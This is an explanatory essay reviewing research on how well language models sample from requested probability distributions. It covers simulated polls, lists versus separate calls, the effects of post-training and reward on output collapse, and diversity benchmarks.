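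For each question, the researchers made 100 calls, each describing one persona by race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and pooled the answers. They also asked, in a single call with no personas, how the population would divide among the five answers. The pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 for the single-call estimates.

Chance accounts for some of this gap, because polling 100 people adds sampling noise that a written description avoids. But 100 fair draws from Pew's own distribution would have an average error of at most about 0.08, a third of the gap. Poorly chosen personas don't explain the gap either, since the error was 0.48 even when the researchers drew personas to match the people who had answered each question.

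The larger problem is that each persona's answers hardly vary. Jang and colleagues ran 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs, and for 80 it gave one answer in more than 90% of runs.

Six demographic facts describe a large group whose members disagree, so a persona built from them should not repeat one answer the way most individuals would if asked twice. Suppose 60% of one group and 55% of an equally large group support a policy, so overall support is 57.5%. A model could have both figures exactly right and still produce a poll with 100% support by giving each group's majority answer every time.

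To test cases where the model knows little about public opinion, Jang and colleagues looked at the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst. Its descriptions had an average error of 0.34 on these questions, compared with 0.49 for its simulated polls. Descriptions were also more accurate than simulated polls on three smaller open models. According to Jang and colleagues, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had already found in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) that descriptions of opinion distributions are more accurate than pooled single answers.

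An error of 0.22 is still large, because it means GPT-4o put 22% of the population on the wrong answers. Without a survey to compare against, a user couldn't tell whether a description was this accurate or much worse.

### What "knows the distribution" can mean

The survey forecasts show knowledge in a stronger sense than the copied probabilities do. Arabi and colleagues asked a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to identify the distribution in a prompt that stated both its family and its parameters. In five of six families, the model named both correctly for at least 90% of targets. This shows knowledge only in a weak sense, because the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

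The model did much worse when it had to write out probabilities for individual outcomes. Its lists of probabilities had a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target. For comparison, the excess TV of its separate draws, measured on families outside the training set, had a median of 0.589. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the second is corrected for chance, but the written probabilities were clearly no better than the draws. (They came from verbalized sampling, a prompting method whose main use is to get varied answers.)

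This model is bad at both describing distributions and drawing from them, with no large gap between the two, but it reads the prompt well. In the ten-coin-flip example, it can copy the phrase "binomial, ten trials, probability 0.5" if the prompt contains it. Calculating that five heads has a probability of 24.6% requires arithmetic, which a small model may get wrong. Answering "5" in 24.6% of calls requires correct token probabilities, and neither reading the prompt nor doing the arithmetic ensures those.

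"The model knows the distribution" could refer to any of these. For GPT-4o on survey questions, it means that the model's forecast is better than its simulated poll. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it means little more than being able to repeat the question.

In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already drawn this distinction. They described situations such as a class's maths scores to five models, including GPT-4, and asked for a sequence of values and the name of the distribution behind it. They concluded that the models understood the distributions but struggled to sample from them. In a preliminary test of whether asking GPT-3.5 for the name would improve its lists of 100 values, the lists remained poor, with an average p-value still below 0.01 for all five distributions.

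A model's description of a distribution can contradict the list that accompanies it. In a simulation of social media users, Gu and colleagues asked models to mark which of 100 posts a user would like. The share of likes the models reported did not match the share in their sequences, so the researchers ignored the reported figures and counted the likes themselves.

### A thousand draws at once or one at a time

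Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between lists and separate draws. For each of their 11 models and 15 distributions, they asked for 1,000 values both in a single list and over separate calls. The distributions included a 70/30 coin, a bell curve and heavy-tailed distributions, which occasionally produce very large values.

When asked to list draws, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%). GPT-4o did best with six, including the 70/30 coin, uniform decimals and the bell curve, while three models passed none. When each draw came from a separate call, only Llama 4 Scout passed any distribution, the 70/30 coin. Seven of the other models had Wasserstein distances of 0.29 to 0.32 on that coin, about what a model would get by always giving the likelier side. In lists, no model's distance was more than 0.16.

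Lists did uniformly better than separate calls on pass rates, but not on distance from the target. Mistral Small 3.2, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B were further from the target with lists, on average across all 15 distributions. This is partly because the Cauchy distribution's extreme values weigh heavily in the average. Although lists were a better option than separate draws, a typical list still failed 14 of the 15 tests.

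### When every call must produce a whole document

Many applications can't use a list of draws, because each call has to produce something longer that contains a random choice. Zhao and colleagues tested two such cases with six models and 1,000 separate calls each.

In one experiment, six models were told to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. All six missed this target badly. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in only 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in only 5.5%. A student who knew no medicine could score nearly 55% on GPT-OSS-120B's questions by always choosing C.

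In the other, the models wrote prompts for an image generator, each describing a person in a coat. The instructions gave census figures for gender and ethnicity, a bell curve for height, and equal shares for seven coat colours.

- Women should have made up 50.5% of the people. They made up 25.0% for GPT-4o and 97.2% for Llama 4 Scout.
- Hispanic people should have made up 20%. GPT-4o described none in 1,000 prompts, while a third of its people were Asian, against a target of 6.5%.
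- Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm. No model exceeded 5.6 cm, and Llama 3.3 70B managed 0.9 cm, so its people were nearly all the same height.
- Llama 3.3 70B gave 96% of its people green coats.

GPT-4o's ethnicity results are an exception to the pattern of always giving the most likely answer. The people it generated were 41.8% White, 33.5% Asian and 24.7% Black, which is varied but in the wrong proportions. Qwen3-32B came fairly close to the right proportions for ethnicity, with a TV distance of about 0.07, but 70.7% of the people it generated were women.

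Zhao and colleagues also tested each attribute alone on five models, to check whether the models had failed because they had to handle four attributes at once. Of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, only DeepSeek V3.2 on gender passed.

### How earlier entries steer later ones

Lists can match a requested distribution better than separate calls because later entries can make up for earlier ones. Yang and Zhang showed this by repeating their biased-coin request but asking for two independent answers in one response. The first answer still jumped from 0 to 1 as p, the requested probability of "1", passed 50%. The second answer zigzagged as p rose, and was nearly always 1 at 49% but nearly always 0 just above 50%.

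The two answers make sense together. When the probability of a 1 is 49%, a model starts with 0, the likelier answer, and then adds a 1, so half the list is 1s. Just above 50%, it starts with 1 and adds a 0. Five models showed this pattern. With three answers per response, the curve for the third answer was even more jagged.

The share of 1s in the whole list gets closer to p, the requested probability of a 1, as the list gets longer. Yang and Zhang score the mismatch from 0, when the share always equals p, to 1, when the share jumps from none to all as p passes 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.501 with two answers in the list, 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten.

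This improvement requires very little randomness. Suppose a model always writes the list whose share of 1s is closest to p. With D answers, the share must be a multiple of 1/D, so it misses p by 1/(4D) on average over all values of p. Yang and Zhang's score is four times the average miss, so this model would score 1/D, or 0.5 for two answers, 0.33 for three and 0.1 for ten. Gemini's score of 0.501 for two answers almost exactly matches this. Its score for three answers is better than rounding allows, so its lists must have varied somewhat from call to call.

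Zhao and colleagues describe longer lists in terms of correction and drift. Let E(N) be the error of a list of N draws, and let N₀ be the shortest length tested. Correction is the largest improvement on E(N₀) at any length up to N. Drift is how far E(N) has risen above the lowest error up to that point. It follows that

E(N) = E(N₀) − correction + drift.

If the error is 0.30 at 50 draws, falls to 0.10 at 300 and rises to 0.25 at 2,000, the final correction is 0.20 and the drift is 0.15. The equation is true of any series of errors, so it labels the fall and the rise without explaining them. In tests of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on two distributions, with lists of 50 to 2,000 values, the error fell at first and then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small deviations build up as a model continues from its own output, which is plausible, but they did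 not test it.

They also report that the error rose gradually as the number of separate calls grew. With independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected error can only fall or level off as draws accumulate, so the rise was either chance or a sign that the calls weren't quite independent and identically distributed.

A program can also request one draw per call and give the model its earlier draws. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a uniform digit and added all of its previous digits to each prompt. The frequencies were reasonably close to uniform, but the model tended to jump away from its recent picks. A fair source gives each digit a one-in-ten chance on every draw, however recently that digit appeared.

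The results were much worse when the prompt included only the most recent digit. Gemini alternated between low digits (mainly 1 and 2) and 7. Even the full history did not produce a bell curve. The method is also slow, because each call has to wait for the one before it.

### Ten flips with the right average

Suppose a user asks for ten flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the model always returns three heads and seven tails in shuffled order. The proportion of heads is right, but the flips are a bad random sample because the number of heads should vary. Ten real flips give no heads about 3% of the time and five or more about 15% of the time.

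The fixed total also makes the flips depend on each other. If the first flip is heads, only two heads remain for nine places, so the chance of heads on the next flip drops from 30% to 22%. After three heads, it drops to zero. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads, and it produces the same kind of repulsion as in Gemini's digits.

The error matters when someone uses the list for more than its average. If each flip represents a shipment with a 30% chance of arriving late, independently of the others, at least five of ten shipments will be late about 15% of the time. A manager who estimated that frequency from a thousand lists with exactly three heads each would get 0%.

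Yang and Zhang asked five models for a list of ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and repeated the request 1,000 times. Independent draws would give exactly one 1 in about 35% of the lists and three or more in about 18%. Most of the models gave exactly one in far more than 35% of their lists. Qwen 3 instead gave no 1s in 98.8% of its lists, so even its overall share of 1s was far below 15%.

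A long list can have the right frequencies but a predictable order. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that when models were asked for 1,024 digits at once, some lists repeated themselves every ten values. If each block of ten contains every digit once, such a list passes any frequency test, but the first ten digits are enough to predict the rest. The first and second values were also biased across repeated runs, and lists drawn from a bell curve always began within a narrow range. Many lists had the wrong number of values.

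That bias at the start makes it risky to ask for a list and keep only the answer at one fixed position. Yang and Zhang tested the last position, hoping that nine earlier answers would be enough to correct the bias. Gemini's tenth answers still missed the requested share by a wide margin.

They also doubt that picking one entry at random from a list would help, because the counts are too regular, but regular counts do no harm for a single pick. If a list always contains three heads in ten and an outside random number selects the position, the pick is heads exactly 30% of the time. Problems arise when someone takes several entries from the same list, or when the average proportion is wrong. For example, if the target is 15% ones but the model always writes a single 1 in every ten entries, the pick is 1 only 10% of the time.

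The regularity of a list is an advantage when the request is for a quota. In the RNA example, 40% of 500 ambiguous reads should go to gene A. A list that assigned exactly 200 of them to gene A would keep the ratio between the genes more precisely than 500 fair draws would. One response can also meet the quotas for a quiz in which each letter should be the correct answer five times, or for a set of images with fixed shares of men and women.

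## Does it follow that instructions cannot work? The argument, premise by premise

Separate calls can't make up for one another as the entries in a list can, and they have missed nearly every distribution that researchers have asked for. It is tempting to conclude that they were bound to miss. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An instruction works by getting a response to obey it.
2. A distribution belongs to many responses, so no single response can obey or break it.
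3. Separate calls share no memory, so they cannot coordinate to produce the right frequencies.
4. Therefore no instruction can secure a distribution over separate calls.

A distribution is a property of many responses, and separate calls cannot coordinate. But the argument's first step is wrong, because an instruction also changes the probabilities that every call draws from. If it moves the probability of "heads" to 0.30, a thousand independent calls will give about 300 heads, usually within 30 or so, and no call needs any information about the others.

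The argument is sound when the user wants an exact count, because hitting one reliably requires coordination between calls. A model that gives heads with a probability of exactly 0.30 would produce exactly 30 heads in 100 separate calls only about 9% of the time. The argument fails when the user wants a distribution, which requires no coordination.

Models sometimes come close to the requested split. In the 2024 forum post on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both models' answers roughly followed the requested percentage over independent calls. Jang and colleagues gave the 70/30 request to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its TV distance over 200 calls was 0.02, about what a perfect sampler would score. This could be luck, because a model that picks A 70% of the time whatever the prompt requests would score equally well. Reversing the percentages would settle whether the model was following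 the prompt. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the argument's claim that success is impossible.

### Temperature 0 is a real exception

With greedy decoding, a fixed prompt gives essentially the same answer on every call, however it is worded. A model gets closest to the target distribution by always giving its most likely answer, which still leaves a TV distance of 0.30 for a 70/30 split and 0.99 for a uniform pick from 1 to 100. A program could put a different random number into each prompt, but then the program supplies the randomness.

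Low temperatures make a target split harder to hit well before they make it impossible. With two possible answers, the odds at temperature T are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. A 70/30 split therefore needs a gap of 0.85 at T = 1, 0.42 at T = 0.5 and 0.085 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.1, a gap that is too wide by 0.1 turns 70% into 86%.

### Are some distributions beyond the reach of any prompt?

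A more careful sceptic could accept all this and claim that, for some distributions, no prompt will produce them. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested something close to this claim on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B. They chose a target next-token distribution and kept the model's weights fixed. Then they used an optimiser, instead of writing instructions, to search for a short prompt that brought the model's output as close to the target as possible.

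They used two main kinds of prompt, hard and soft. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so a user could in principle type it. A soft prompt consists of vectors like the ones the model looks up for each token, but the optimiser can set them to any values, including ones that match no token. This makes soft prompts more powerful, but nobody can write them out as text.

To score each attempt, Wang and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the target P and the model's output Q:

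KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is 0 for a perfect match and grows when Q gives too little probability to tokens that P makes likely. They varied the targets by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability. It reaches about 17 bits when all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely.

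Soft prompts matched low-entropy targets almost perfectly, but the error peaked at moderate entropy and fell again towards the top of the range. All four models showed this pattern, and so did models with random, untrained weights. That counts against the explanation that pretraining teaches models to concentrate probability on a single next token. Wang and colleagues suspect the network's architecture or the softmax (the step that turns logits into probabilities), but they leave the cause open.

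One known limit is the softmax bottleneck. The network computes each token's logit as the dot product of a vector that summarises the prompt and a vector that represents the token. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so a model can't set every logit independently.

This limit hardly matters for a coin, because only the gap between two logits has to be right. Moving the prompt's vector can in principle produce any gap if the two tokens have different vectors. The targets in *Distribution Prompting* were far more demanding because they fixed the probability of every token in the vocabulary. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, near the easy end of the scale.

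A uniform pick from 1 to 100 has 6.6 bits of entropy and could be harder. But Wang and colleagues found that moderate-entropy targets became easier when a few tokens held much of the probability. Targets copied from a language model's output were also easier, even when the output came from a different model or when the researchers shuffled which token got which probability. So entropy alone is only a fairly weak guide to whether a particular request is feasible.

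There are two more reasons not to read the hump as proof of impossibility. The results depended a lot on where the search started, so a failed search may only mean that the optimiser missed a good prompt. Also, where soft prompts failed at moderate entropy, the model's output was too spread out. Whatever causes the hump is therefore a poor explanation for collapse, where the output is too concentrated, as when GPT-4o answers 42 in 78% of calls.

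In a small follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues used targets closer to what users ask for, each uniform over 100 randomly chosen tokens of one type, such as nouns or verbs. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the optimiser got closer to the target with the base model in all three cases. This suggests post-training makes such distributions harder to reach, even when an optimiser designs the prompt.

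### What a reward pushes towards

Another strong version of the argument is that post-training can perhaps never reward the right mix of responses, because it scores them one at a time. According to Jang and colleagues, single-answer rewards make repeating one best answer optimal.

The mathematics is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and r(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

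J = Σ p(y) r(y).

J is an average of the rewards weighted by the response probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities and can't exceed the largest reward. A model that always gives the best-scoring response reaches that maximum. Suppose the prompt asks for 70% A and 30% B, and the reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. A perfect 70/30 sampler gets an average reward of 0.57, while a model that always answers A gets 0.60. Training on this reward would push the model away from the requested 70/30 split.

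If A and B earn the same reward, every mix of the two earns that reward too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves more generally that, for an objective with no extra terms, any distribution over the correct responses is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single response. The tied reward therefore favors neither a 70/30 split nor collapse onto one answer.

The training process can break the tie anyway. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the odds between two answers change when idealised gradient ascent adjusts the logits:

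d/dt log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A)·a(A) − p(B)·a(B)

Here a is the advantage, an answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose A and B both earn 1, an invalid reply earns 0, and the three have current probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.04. This is positive, so A's lead over B grows because A was already more common, even though both earn the same reward.

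Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't quite support their claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If the model gives only answers A and B and both earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 0, and their odds don't change except through random noise in training. The effect occurs only when the model also gives some worse answers, and it weakens as training removes them. It can still greatly reduce variety before then. In one of their experiments, a program trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had to find high-reward areas on a grid. Four areas were equally good, but the program put most of its probability on one.

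### Adding a penalty for change

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

J − b·KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is the reference model's distribution and b sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Differentiate with respect to each p(y), using a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

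r(y) − b[log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging shows that p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b). For any two answers, this means

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/b).

Training multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. If A earns 0.5 more than B and b is 0.1, the factor is exp(5), about 148. A reference model that gave A 70% of the time would then give it 99.7% of the time after training. With a reward difference of 0.01, it would give A only about 72% of the time.

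When the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. A penalised objective therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable, but it doesn't correct an existing imbalance either, so a 70/30 or 95/5 split stays as it was. The odds change only if the reward favours one answer, and human raters' preference for familiar text could easily produce such a difference.

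Scoring single responses can, however, produce the right mix. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a penalised objective recovers a target mixture exactly if the reward is higher for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and lower for those it produces too often. For example, if the reference model splits its answers 50/50 between A and B, and b = 0.1, the formula gives a target mix of 70/30 when A's reward is 0.1 × ln(7/3), or about 0.085, higher than B's.

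But this reward depends on the model's current odds. If the reference model gave A 90% of the time, B would have to earn about 0.135 more than A to reach the same target. A rater who judges whether an individual answer is good can't produce those numbers. So ordinary rewards don't push the model towards a requested mix, and often push it away.

### Before and after post-training

If post-training makes models worse at random draws, base models should do better than the models built from them. Jang and colleagues compared three such pairs on their five targets, with 200 calls per target. Each cell below gives the base model's TV distance, then the instruction-tuned model's. The last two columns give the scores, without sampling noise, of two crude strategies. The first ignores the percentages and chooses evenly among the options, and the second always gives a most likely answer.

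| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Even choice | Always a likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1 to 5 | 0.11 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
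| Mean, including a fair coin | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The instruction-tuned model has the higher mean in every pair, and a second run with different random numbers gave the same ordering. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned version matches total collapse on every target. Llama's result on 70/30 is the only clear exception in the table.

Other comparisons, which use only uniform targets, give the same result. Ansari computed exact probabilities for a random number from 1 to 30 in 15 pairs of models, and all 15 became less uniform after instruction tuning. The smallest change was from 0.145 to 0.260, for SmolLM2-1.7B. OLMo-2-7B went from 0.063 to 0.520, and Google's gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 to 0.966, close to the maximum possible for 30 numbers. The base and tuned models had to give the number at the same position in the text, so chatty openings don't explain the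 difference.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports the probabilities that two base models and their post-trained versions gave to the digits 0 to 9. OLMo3-7B-Base gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, while OLMo3-7B-Think, with its reasoning switched off, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The total variation distance from uniform, calculated from the published probabilities, rises after post-training from about 0.11 to 0.65 for OLMo3 and from about 0.12 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B.

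Post-training doesn't always strengthen a preference that the base model already had. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that the Llama 3.1 base models already picked 7 slightly more often than any other number from 0 to 10, and that post-training greatly increased its share. But Ansari found that the base version of gemma-3-4b picked 17 slightly less often than a uniform draw would, while the tuned version picked it with a probability of 0.9996. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but the tuned version almost never picked it and gave 15 with a probability of 0.993.

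Tuning also changed which kinds of numbers the models avoided. Ansari's base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as chance would, but the tuned models almost never gave them for the range 1 to 100. The base models already gave endpoints, such as 1 and 100, less often than chance would, and tuning nearly eliminated them. Under the formula above, equal rewards can't produce these changes, because they leave the reference odds unchanged. Something in the post-training examples or rewards must treat 17 and 20 differently, at least indirectly.

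### Stage by stage

Two families of models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 on their five targets, and West and Potts tested checkpoints from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for Llama 3.1, on a game of hide-and-seek. The model picks one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knows the model's probabilities searches the place it is most likely to pick. A model that picked each place with equal probability would lose 14% of rounds.

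| Stage | OLMo-2 7B, mean TV | Tülu 3 8B, rounds lost | Tülu 3 70B, rounds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| After preference training | 0.411 | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 77.6% | 66.8% |

Results get worse at each stage in all three columns, with the smallest decline at the last stage. The 70B model did better than the 8B model at this game, but when West and Potts asked for single random integers, the 70B models were further from uniform than the 8B models. This was also true of the base versions.

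To check whether more training of any kind could have the same effect, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model pretrained on trillions more tokens, with no training on instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540. So the amount of training doesn't seem to be the problem.

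The comparisons in three model families have a weakness. Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples before each question, because base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, but gave the instruction-tuned models only the request, in a chat format. The examples could have helped the base models vary their answers.

Another of their experiments deals with this. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a number α, and added the result to the base model's weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned one, and 1.25 goes further in the same direction. Every version got the same prompt with three examples.

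| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Apart from a tiny dip at the start for OLMo-2, the error rises with α. For Qwen2.5, the gap between the base and tuned models is 0.26 here, compared with 0.34 when the prompts differed. The prompt format may therefore account for some of the original gap, but most of it comes from the weights. This is the best evidence that instruction tuning itself causes the change.

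### Reward can't be the whole cause

All three base models also failed both uneven five-way targets, with TV distances of 0.30 or more. Their scores on those targets are similar to what a model would get by ignoring the percentages and choosing evenly, and their overall average of about 0.20 is close to the 0.18 that choosing evenly would get. They did better than an even choice on the 70/30 target, so they may have followed the percentages to some extent. But these results don't show that they could sample accurately from a stated distribution and then lost that ability in post-training.

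Post-training clearly removes spread from a model's answers. A model whose answers are loosely spread scores well on a uniform target whether or not it is following the request, and most of the evidence on base models comes from uniform targets. Going back to a base model would make the answers vary more, but a request for a 50/20/10/10/10 split would probably still fail.

Misreading the instruction doesn't fully explain why the base models miss uneven targets. When Jang and colleagues asked the Llama base model for lists of 20 draws, its TV distances on the two uneven five-way targets were 0.17 and 0.11, compared with 0.33 and 0.30 for separate calls. The gap between listed and separate draws therefore existed before post-training. The instruction-tuned version did slightly better than the base model on lists, at 0.10 and 0.06, but worse on separate draws.

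Collapse can also happen without any reward. Mistral's developers say they made the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its mean TV rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 0.085 of the total 0.206 rise (about 41%), before preference training begins. The calculations about rewards can't explain that part of the rise.

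Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum because it trains the model to reproduce the frequencies in its examples. Examples in the right proportions should therefore teach the right distribution, and Baldelli and colleagues found that fine-tuning on single sampled answers works. However, ordinary instruction data often has only one response per prompt. Repeated training on that response pushes its probability towards 1, even if many others would have been equally good. This could plausibly teach a model overconfidence from examples alone, though the OLMo-2 and Mistral results don't test this directly.

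The formulas also describe only prompts that appear in training, where requests for a 70/30 coin are presumably rare. If rewards are the reason models miss the 70/30 split, the tendency to give one best answer must carry over from other kinds of question, such as sums with a single correct result. That seems likely enough, but the derivation doesn't establish it.

We can't separate the causes using the stage-by-stage results either, because each stage starts from the output of the one before. Reinforcement learning adds only 0.031 to OLMo-2's error, which could mean that it does little harm or that little variety was left after the earlier stages. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their before-and-after comparisons cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo-2 base model, without fine-tuning it first, would show how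 much of the damage comes from rewards alone.

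## Varied answers and correctly distributed answers

A user who wants a different story on every visit is asking for diversity, with no percentages for the model to match. Calibrated sampling is stricter because each answer has to come up at its target frequency. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

If the target is 90% A and 10% B, a model that gives each answer half the time is as diverse as two answers allow, but its TV distance from the target is 0.40. A model that matches the target exactly can look repetitive, since it gives only A in about 35% of ten-call runs. Counting different answers can therefore favor the wrong model.

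Variety and correct distribution overlap more when the target distribution covers many values. Ten fair picks from 1 to 100 include between nine and ten different numbers on average, so a model that keeps answering 42 is neither varied nor correctly distributed. More variety would bring its answers closer to a fair distribution, but wouldn't be enough to make them fair.

### What one call can do about "different"

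A model can't compare its answers across separate calls, so a sensible reading of "Give me a different answer each time" is to pick from a wide range so that calls rarely agree. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent calls agree with probability Σ p(y)². With 50 equally likely answers, that is 2%. If one answer has a probability of 0.5, the calls agree at least 25% of the time, however many rare answers share the other half.

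A program can instead put the earlier answers in the prompt, as in the test of Gemini's random digits. "Name a colour other than red, blue or green" is a per-response target, and a model can meet it without randomness by giving its most likely remaining answer each time. But the answers are then no longer draws from a fixed distribution. With the 90/10 target, a model that must avoid its earlier answers gives A, then B, and then has no allowed answer left.

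*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Paraphrasing the prompt for each call helped only slightly, as did a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told the model to give every user a novel answer. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for another, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight people. This shows that the models could produce other answers, but they did so much more when the prompt contained the answers to avoid.

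### Counting different answers

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten separate answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted the different ones.

Deciding which answers count as different is hard. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer, because a reader who has seen one gains little from the other. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix, so the counts of different answers are rough by either figure.

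A second score, called utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With p = 0.8 and k = 10, a model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

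| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of the 20 models, but many were poor, and its utility is well below Gemma 2 2B's. Smaller models mostly gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family, with some exceptions such as GPT-4o mini, which scored 2.65, slightly below GPT-4o. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

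For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five of GPT-4o's printed answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious a model should vary its answers here. One person would probably give the same answer every time, and the variety appears only when many people are asked.

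A request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die is less ambiguous. GPT-4o's printed rolls were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Four of the five numbers are different, but five fair rolls would fall within such a narrow range only about 1% of the time. The people's choices were also skewed, since five of the eight chose 17 or higher and nobody went below 7. A model could therefore match human variety on this prompt without matching the distribution of a fair die.

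### The same ideas from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also give similar responses. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then computed the similarity of pairs of responses on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1.

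The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same social media motto word for word. Consulting several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the problem. The original study's baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of same-request pairs in the original study. Some excess similarity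 remains, but a good part of the raw score comes from answering the same question.

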